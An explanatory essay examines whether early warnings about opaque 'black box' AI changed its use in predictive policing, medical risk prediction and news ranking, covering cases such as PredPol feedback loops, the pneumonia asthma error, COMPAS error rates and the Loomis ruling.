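# Did early warnings about opaque AI change its use in policing, healthcare and news ranking?

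## What makes an AI system opaque, and how to tell whether a warning changed its use

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by its decisions cannot see why it produced an output. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers, journalists and institutes warned that such systems were entering police work, hospitals and news feeds. Police forces were buying predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Hospitals were adopting models that estimate a patient's risk, and social media companies relied on recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or news items each user sees. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, went further and recommended that core public agencies stop using black boxes.

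Several US police forces dropped their prediction software in the years after the early warnings, and governments wrote rules on disclosure and purchasing. The warnings may not have caused these changes. Tight budgets, poor results, lawsuits and elections also end contracts, and a city that abandons a tool after a critical report might have done so anyway. Counting laws can also overstate a warning's effect, because a warning can lead to a law that nobody obeys. Judging the effect of a warning therefore requires knowing what kind of opacity the critics had in mind, how far the change went, and what else was happening at the time.

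### Where opacity comes from

In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model. *The Tyranny of Data* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) uses her three categories and matches each with a remedy.

New York City's school admissions lottery is a case of deliberate secrecy. An algorithm matches students to schools using priority rules and random numbers, and officials do not disclose the process to parents. They cite trade secrecy and a fear that parents would game the system, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. The remedy is a legal duty to disclose, and Cofone and Strandburg think the usual objections to it are weaker than they sound. Disclosure leads to serious gaming only if the system relies on a crude stand-in for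 what it is supposed to measure, people can change the trait in question (unlike age or a criminal record), the change is easy to make, and it makes them look more deserving without making them so. A city that commissions a custom-built tool has already paid for its development through the contract, so the vendor does not need trade secrecy to recover the cost. The trade secrecy objection is stronger for off-the-shelf products. de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, was more cautious and concluded that for the time being only oversight bodies should get full disclosure, partly because releasing datasets to the public would compromise people's privacy.

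Disclosure does little for people who cannot understand what the vendor discloses. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, found agency officials who could not explain, in public or in court, the automated systems they had commissioned. To address this, Lepri and colleagues recommend education and independent experts who can advise the people affected.

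Some AI systems are too complex for even experts to explain. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that the developers of AlphaGo, a program that beat human champions at the board game Go, could not explain its moves. Opening the whole training process to inspection does not help. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the training of neural networks to complex natural systems, in which small differences at the start can lead to large ones later, and feedback and context make it hard to say why the network ended up as it did. For this kind of opacity, Lepri and colleagues propose using models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) instead favours keeping the complex model and adding tools to explain it. Cofone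 and Strandburg point out that designers choose how complex to make a system, so complexity can serve as an excuse in the same way as secrecy.

Real systems often combine these sources. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) classifies it as a plain case of trade secrecy, since any reviewer with statistical training could follow its method if given access. But the score draws on more than 130 factors and leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) suspects that many judges do not know about this omission. She also calculates that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.)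 Publishing the formula would let a statistician find such problems, but a judge in a busy courtroom would still need someone to point them out.

### What the remedies can and cannot reveal

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how each input affects the output. Rudin's example is a list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, which predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Reading a model can expose errors that accuracy figures don't show. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for patients with lung infections that rated people with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, which the model did not take into account. A doctor reading the model would immediately question a rule that asthma lowers risk.

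Whether readable models are less accurate is still in dispute, and the answer seems to vary with the data. Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful variables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports her. Its readable model scored 0.8430, and four rivals of greater complexity scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, reports a gap that a hospital might reasonably care about. The black box scored 0.917 and the readable model 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

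Readable models also help people less than one would hope. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that worked identically but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs could better predict what it would do, but they were no better at following it when it was right. Visible workings made them worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. *No silver bullet* notes that people who inspect decision trees and rule lists by hand often cannot work out a correct and concise reason for a given prediction.

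An after-the-fact explanation leaves the opaque model in place and uses a second method to explain its output. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model, and since it does not, it must be wrong in some cases. A user who knows that the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time cannot tell which cases make up the other 10%. Even an explanation that always matched the model's output could misdescribe how the model produces it. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US arrest data, so an explanation that refers to race could mimic a model that never uses race.

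*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much such explanations depend on the choice of model. The study applied the same explanation method to models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets and 93,510 pairs. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two rankings of important factors differed substantially. In one of the paper's illustrations, two models both rate a defendant as high risk, but one explanation puts past convictions first and the other puts age first. The defendant would have reason to ask which explanation to contest.

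Language models can explain their answers in their own words, and the evidence for these explanations is somewhat better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on cases such as a patient who may have heart disease. A second model tried to predict what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor that read them got the answer wrong.

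An audit is a check of a system against stated criteria by someone other than those who run it. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the system. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests and found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. This finding about errors does not depend on ProPublica's separate inference that the tool took race into account, which Rudin rejects. Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to use error rates as an easy first signal, because publishing them exposes no trade secret and helps nobody to game the system. But an auditor sees only what the criteria cover and the operator supplies, and an operator can supply a well-behaved substitute for the real model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore treats outside checks as a lower bound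 on fairness, "not a certificate", and recommends that auditors inspect the model directly.

External validation tests a model's accuracy on people or places whose data were not used to build it. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* recounts a well-known failure in which a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did very well at first and then badly on outside data. The model had picked up traces of a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were very ill. No one had to understand the network to discover that it performed badly elsewhere. External validation might well miss the asthma error, though. If other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively, the prediction will look accurate there too, but acting on it will still be dangerous.

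Two further remedies are impact assessments and purchasing rules. An impact assessment sets out a system's purpose, risks and safeguards before the system is used. It records what an agency knew and intended at that time, which helps others hold the agency to it later, but it contains forecasts and not results. A purchasing rule is a condition that a public body or hospital must meet, or impose on a vendor, when it buys a system. Buyers have the most leverage at the time of purchase, when they can use the contract to make the vendor release information to courts and the public. The rule does not affect tools already in use unless their contracts come up for renewal. The buyer must also be able to judge what the vendor supplies. Cofone and Strandburg liken these systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to assess even after using them.

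### How far a change went

A rule and a change in practice are different outcomes, and so are a change and a lasting change. The scale below separates them.

| Level of effect | Evidence that would establish it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | A public body, company or court responds to the warning on the record | Any decision |
| Rule made | A law, policy or contract term takes effect | Compliance |
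| Rule obeyed | Registers, assessments or audits exist and meet the rule's terms | Any difference in how people use the system |
| Use changed | An organisation withdraws, restricts, replaces or redesigns the system | Permanence |
| Change lasted | Years later the new practice is still in place, and no similar system has come back | Proof that the warning was the cause |

An organisation doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. A police chief can cancel a contract when no rule requires it, and a hospital can file all the required documents and keep using the same model in the same way.

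### Whether the warning was the cause

Four tests help show whether a warning changed a system's use: timing, the reasons decision-makers recorded, comparison with places that faced no such criticism, and rival explanations. Suppose police in the invented city of Larkhaven have paid $300,000 a year since 2016 for software that forecasts burglaries. In June 2018 a university reports that the vendor keeps its method secret and that the forecasts send patrols mostly to two poor districts. The council holds a hearing but makes no rule. In June 2021 the city drops the software in a budget that cuts police spending by 6%.

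The report came first, so it could have been a cause, but three years is a long delay. How much the delay matters depends on the contract. If the police renewed it in 2019 and again in 2020, they twice chose to keep the software knowing about the criticism, which counts against the report being a cause. If they had signed a five-year contract in 2016 with no way out, then 2021 was their first real chance to leave, and the delay is only weak evidence against it.

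Suppose next that the chief's budget memo gives two reasons, the price and the lack of any visible fall in burglaries, and does not mention the report. This is evidence that money and poor results led to the decision, but it is not conclusive, because officials have their own motives for the reasons they give. A chief may blame the budget to avoid admitting that critics were right, and a mayor up for re-election may claim to have listened to them. Emails and drafts from before the decision deserve more weight than press statements from after it.

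The comparison group is twelve similar cities that used the same software and faced no local report. Six of them cut police spending in 2021, and five of those six dropped the software. Only one of the six that made no cut dropped it. Larkhaven therefore acted much like a city with a budget cut and no critics. If only one of the six cities that cut spending had dropped the software, the report would look far more important. The comparison can still mislead, because officials elsewhere may have read about Larkhaven and so been exposed to the criticism too, and researchers may have picked Larkhaven because its software was unusually bad. Small samples are also a problem. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and found more strain where the systems were most capable, but those cases also tended to have the weakest institutions, and six cases were too few to separate the two explanations.

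Each rival explanation should leave different evidence. If money was the reason, other items of similar cost and little proven use should have been cut from the same budget. If poor results were the reason, there should be an evaluation that predates the decision. But the report may have contributed in either case. If the council ordered the evaluation at the 2018 hearing because of the report, then the report led indirectly to the cancellation. Similarly, the budget cut explains why the police had to give something up in 2021, but not why they gave up this software and kept, say, their licence-plate readers. A budget file that ranked the software first for removal because it was "controversial" would show that the report influenced what was cut.

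The budget is the better explanation for Larkhaven on these facts, since there is no such file and no link between the hearing and an evaluation. The city reached "acknowledged" in 2018 and "use changed" in 2021 without ever making a rule. What the city does when the money returns is further evidence. If the police buy a similar, equally secret forecasting product from another vendor in 2023 and aim it at the same districts, the change did not last, and it is even less likely that the criticism ended the first contract.

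## 2015 to 2018: the warnings and what they asked for

The early warnings drew on a few examples. Apart from ProPublica's study of COMPAS scores, which US courts were already using, the best known came from experiments on past records that showed what could go wrong if a hospital or police force relied on a model. No one had yet observed that harm in practice, so a vendor could reply that its own product was different, and outsiders could not check without access to it. Critics often asked for this access, though some wanted public bodies to stop using opaque systems altogether.

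### Medicine: the pneumonia model and Deep Patient

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. On one dataset, it scored 0.86 out of 1 for ranking patients by risk, while logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. The project still rejected the network and went ahead with logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

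The project had also tried a method that produced readable rules, which revealed the asthma error mentioned earlier. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death fit the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept others like them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern.

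The team could have fixed the asthma error in the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They were more worried about errors they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had the same asthma error, but the team could see it there and fix it by changing a single weight.

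The 2015 paper described a way to keep most of the accuracy of opaque models while letting doctors see how a prediction is made. Its model calculates each patient's risk score by adding separate terms, one for each factor such as age, asthma or heart rate, plus a few for pairs such as age and cancer. Each term is a curve or chart that a doctor can inspect, redraw or delete. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model scored 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a popular opaque method. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason, neither of which had been found in the 1990s project.

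In a second test, the model predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, using 3,956 facts about each patient and more than 4,000 terms. It was as accurate as the best opaque model tested, but its size limited how readable it was. No doctor would read 4,000 charts, one for each term, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients.

The pneumonia story changed as others retold it. The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a post from October 2017, cites an AI system "used to triage pneumonia patients" that missed a major risk factor. By Caruana's account, the network was never used on patients. The researchers themselves decided to hold it back, two decades before the public warnings, so the case is better evidence that the danger was real than that hospitals were ignoring it.

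In April 2017, Will Knight's MIT Technology Review article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* brought the problem to a wider audience. Knight argued that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, should not spread into medicine, finance and other fields until its makers understood it better and its users could hold it to account. His main medical example was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It seemed to predict schizophrenia surprisingly well, although doctors find the condition very hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the team, told Knight, speaking of such models, that "we don't know how they work".

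The result looks less mysterious in the technical paper, *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used records up to the end of 2013 to predict diagnoses made in 2014 for 76,214 patients. For schizophrenia the program scored 0.853, but the same prediction method scored 0.791 on the raw records without deep learning, so much of the predictive information was already in those records. For some common conditions, such as high blood pressure, the program scored below 0.6. The researchers conceded that its features were hard to interpret and proposed adding a tool to show doctors what had driven each prediction. They had tested the program only on past records from one health system, and they described its use in clinics as a future step.

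### Policing: Oakland and the feedback loop

Deep Patient was opaque because it was complex, but the best-known warning about predictive policing concerned a formula that its vendor, PredPol, had published. PredPol, one of the largest US suppliers, treated crimes like earthquakes. Each place had a background rate of crime, and each new crime raised the forecast for that place by an amount that faded with time. The company said the software used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no personal information.

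Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this formula on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The formula would have sent police back to the places that already had the most recorded drug crime. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

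Lum and Isaac then assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. Over the simulated year, the software's forecasts placed a steadily larger share of crime in the areas it had already picked.

Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs where they live. HRDAG, a human rights research group, published Lum's replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She said that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an independent measure of it existed, that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that the 20% experiment did not depend on the drug-use estimate. These are good answers about the mechanism, but they do not establish how large the effect was in any city that used PredPol, because the study contained no forecasts that PredPol had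 issued to a police force. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that independent studies remained scarce because the companies had not released their raw data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why such a loop arises. They modelled the crime record as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The chance that the next ball added belongs to district A is

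n_A × λ_A / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for a district and λ is the chance that a patrol there finds a crime. An accurate record would grow in proportion to λ alone. Because n is in the formula too, past patrols count as evidence of crime.

Suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 20% of the time in district B. B should then get two thirds of the patrols. The record starts with ten crimes in each district, and the police make 100 patrols per round, divided according to the record. On average, this happens:

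| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 57% |
| 2 | 43 | 57 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 65% |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 68% |
| 5 | 32 | 68 | 3.2 | 13.6 | 70% |

B's share passes the correct figure of 67% in the fourth round, reaches 80% by round 15 and eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues showed that even when the rates are as close as 10% and 11%, the police eventually send every patrol to the second district. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting record and on luck, so the police never learn that the districts are alike.

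Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where patrols go. If these reports carry half the weight in the example above, the paper's formula gives B a final share of 73%, which is well below 100% but still too high.

The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger share where there are more patrols. In round 5, B gets 68% of the patrols, so the police discard 68% of the crimes that patrols find there and keep about 4.3. In A they discard 32% and keep about 2.2. The ratio is now two to one, which matches the true rates.

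Ensign and colleagues tested this on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. PredPol's published formula also came close to the right split on average once the researchers filtered its inputs, although individual runs still varied a lot. They warned that the correction might fail if patrols and residents do not record crime in proportion to how much occurs, and there is good evidence that they do not.

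A police force can apply the correction without knowing how the model works. It needs only the forecasts and a record of which crimes its patrols discovered and which ones residents reported. Publishing the formula would have done little to solve this problem, and PredPol had already published it.

### News ranking: undisclosed criteria

Critics of news ranking had less information to work with, because the companies kept both the formula and the data secret. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms in journalism, complained in 2016 that algorithms "sit in opaque black boxes" (quoted in EduTech Wiki's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*). The same year, in the magazine Communications of the ACM, he set out what operators could disclose. They could name the people responsible and their goals, describe the data and the model's inputs and weights, and publish its error rates. They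 could also tell users that an algorithm was in use. On a news feed, this would include whether the feed is personalised and what it has filtered out.

Readers would learn from these disclosures what a feed is designed to favour, but they might not learn why a particular story appeared. Knight reported that even the engineers who build recommendation apps cannot fully explain the apps' behaviour.

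Companies could also object that publishers would game any disclosed criteria. Rudin answers this objection for product ratings by arguing that if a rating measures quality accurately, firms can raise their scores only by making better products. This answer is less convincing for news. Expected clicks are a crude measure of a story's value to the reader, and a publisher who knows that a feed ranks by them can write more enticing headlines without improving the reporting. Disclosure would then make the feed worse, but it would also expose the criterion's weakness.

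### What institutions asked for

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. DARPA wanted methods that would keep the accuracy of modern machine learning while helping users understand the results and judge when to trust them. The programme funded research but placed no duty on anyone who used an opaque system.

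USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (January 2017) addressed those users directly. USACM was the US policy body of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The statement sets out seven principles: awareness of possible bias, access and redress for people affected, accountability, explanation, data provenance (a description of how the builders collected the training data), auditability, and validation and testing.

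The wording is milder than the headings suggest. USACM only "encouraged" institutions to explain their procedures and decisions, and it let them restrict access to data to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to stop people from gaming the system. The accountability principle is firmer and makes institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when no one can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. A hospital could therefore use an opaque model and still meet much of the statement if it tested the model, kept records and took responsibility for the results.

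The AI Now Institute made the strongest demand. The first recommendation in its *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) is that core public agencies in what it calls high-stakes domains, such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems." This covers models that agencies build themselves or license from vendors, and the "unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models". The report bases the recommendation on due process, the right to fair treatment when the state makes a decision about someone. At a minimum, it recommends that the public be able to audit, test and review these systems, and that agencies be accountable for them under set standards.

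In the first sentence of the recommendation, the institute tells agencies to stop, but the last sentence would apparently let them continue if they opened their systems to inspection. An agency that published its code and test results could claim to have complied, even if the model remained too complex for anyone to follow. The institute also admitted in its post that no established methods existed for assessing AI systems in use, so agencies had no agreed test to pass. To fill that gap, it recommended trials before release, monitoring afterwards, and standards for auditing and for tracking training data.

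In a November 2018 paper, Rudin made a narrower proposal that would be easier to enforce. For certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, the black box added, and vendors would have to try interpretable methods first. Rudin contrasted this with EU data protection law, which she read as requiring only an explanation, and not clearly requiring it to be accurate or complete.

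Her paper also criticised DARPA's call for proposals, which included a chart of accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart had no units and was not based on data. Rudin's experience helping to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid contradicted it. The competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

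Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models have drawbacks too. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem. One approach is to minimise the model's error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Many organisations lack the specialists to do this work, and a vendor may struggle to charge for a model that fits on an index card. She thought only policy could overcome that commercial problem, but warned that too broad a mandate might drive companies away from useful work.

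### The reply that accuracy matters more

Others thought the demand for explanations was a mistake. According to AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government site on patient safety, the same magazine published *Deep learning is a black box, but health care won't mind*, a report on algorithms that identify skin cancers, sixteen days after Knight's article. In January 2018 Vijay Pande, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied to Knight and the AI Now Institute by name in the New York Times. He argued that doctors cannot fully explain how they reach their conclusions either. Pande's *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare* calls the black box "more of a feature, not a bug", because researchers can examine the inside of a model more easily than the inside of a human mind. He still accepted that AI needs oversight.

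In *Fear the Black Box*, Berjon accused Pande of unwarranted confidence. The comparison with doctors leaves out that patients trust doctors partly because they can question them, seek a second opinion and sue, and because a licensing board can stop a doctor from practising. One doctor's blind spot also harms fewer people than an error in software that hundreds of hospitals use.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, that hospitals should insist on rigorous testing of a model for a specific purpose, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients. Medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and the evidence that it helped justified its use. Some computer scientists also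 doubted the available explanations. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) that models sold as interpretable often do not work well.

The pneumonia network is a hard case for this view because it was the most accurate model on test data but would still have endangered patients. The test did not measure what would happen if hospitals used the predictions to decide whom to treat. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that a model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma is right for an insurer, who wants to know what usually happens, but wrong for a doctor choosing a treatment. London's argument still holds if "tested" means a trial of the model in use. Neither the pneumonia network nor Deep Patient had met that demanding standard, and trials of medical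 AI became common only later. A trial might have exposed the asthma error only after patients had suffered from it, whereas the readable rule revealed it in advance.

### Eight demands that outsiders can check

The critics disagreed about whether to stop, open up, test or replace opaque systems. They made eight demands specific enough to check.

1. Public agencies stop using black boxes in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education (AI Now Institute). The evidence would be cancelled contracts and withdrawn systems.
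2. Operators disclose that an algorithm is in use, what it is meant to achieve, and which data and criteria it relies on (Diakopoulos). For news feeds, this includes what the feed filters out.
3. Developers or users test a system before release and publish the methods and results (AI Now Institute; USACM encouraged publication).
4. Someone monitors the system after release, in the places and groups where it is used, and answers to the public for the findings (AI Now Institute).
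5. Institutions keep records of models, data and decisions that allow an audit, and agencies open their systems to public review (USACM, AI Now Institute).
6. Builders describe where the training data came from and how it may be biased (USACM). Police forces also separate crimes that patrols discover from crimes that residents report, and correct for the difference, as the work of Ensign and colleagues implies.
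7. People affected by a decision can get an explanation and challenge the result (USACM).
8. Organisations use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions when it performs as well as the black box, or at least publish the comparison (Rudin).

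## From 2016: courts rule on secret and unexplained scores

Critics wanted people to be able to challenge decisions and have them explained. Courts began to address this demand early, because a defendant or benefit claimant can go to court without waiting for a new law. The best-known case, over COMPAS, ended in July 2016 with a ruling that judges could keep using a score whose formula neither they nor the defendant could see. Courts in Arkansas, Idaho, the Netherlands and Britain were stricter with other systems, and the EU's highest court later ruled on what companies must explain about automated decisions.

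### COMPAS and its error rates

COMPAS dates from 1998 and had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. One part of a COMPAS report covers needs such as housing and drug treatment, and the other rates the person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

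ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the ratings of 7,214 defendants with their records over the next two years. It treats a medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these rates:

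| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

According to ProPublica's response to Northpointe, the company argued that the tool was unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. The last row of the table supports the claim of similar accuracy, since a medium or high rating was about equally predictive for both groups.

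Both sides' figures can be right at once. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of people with a medium or high rating who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders who get such a rating. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

For Black defendants this is 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 45%. If the tool had worked exactly as well for white defendants, with the same v and t, it would have wrongly flagged only about 27% of them, because their p is lower. Most of the gap would therefore remain even in a tool that met Northpointe's standard perfectly. "Reoffending" was also measured by new criminal cases, which depend partly on where police look for crime, as the Oakland study showed for drug arrests.

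*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had failed to apply a cutoff date to some of its cases, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error would change p and v above, but it hardly changed the rates of wrongly flagged and wrongly cleared defendants, which had drawn most of the attention.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple model using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives accuracies of 65.4% for COMPAS, 66.6% for a simple model with seven inputs, and about the same for the two-input model. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each. The participants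 averaged 62% accuracy. Their finding about people has held up less well, since *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 Dressel and Farid counted belong to the needs part of the report. If so, the figure of more than 130 factors that Rudin and others used is wrong for the risk score, and her estimate of how often typing mistakes would affect it is too high. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their model on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. This is a weak objection to a model with two inputs and thousands of cases, although a test in another county would have been useful. equivant took the equal accuracy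 as confirmation that COMPAS works. A court deciding what to buy might well disagree, since a two-input formula would have been just as accurate.

The risk scores judges read were opaque because their formulas were secret. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is a simple weighted sum. They found only one working system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Warnings about neural networks that nobody can follow therefore barely applied to the scores judges were reading.

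### What State v. Loomis allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the rating when denying him probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

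Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, it described groups and not him, and it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the court noted that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could verify the 21 questions and answers in it, such as how many times police had arrested him. This answered only part of his objection, because he could have corrected a wrong number of arrests but could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

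The court did not know how COMPAS worked. The two sides disagreed about whether the software treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and that "few answers were available". The court had rejected Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over her objection. The majority still held that taking sex into account makes the score more accurate. ProPublica's data support this. In Broward County, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating.

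Judges may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must carry these limits and five written warnings:

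1. The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people.
3. Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
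5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison but may not use a high score to send someone there, yet a person denied diversion goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make it much harder to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell the difference if the trial judge lists enough other reasons. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this.

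### Whether judges used the scores differently

*Loomis* reached the level of "rule made", but there is little evidence that it changed sentencing. Loudermilk Bhatia's undergraduate thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024), used Wisconsin prison data and found no link between a person's COMPAS risk level and the length of their sentence. That result would fit judges obeying the ruling, but it would also fit judges having largely ignored the score all along, and the thesis has no comparison with sentences before 2016. The seriousness of the crime could also hide a link, since someone with no criminal record may get a long sentence for a grave offence.

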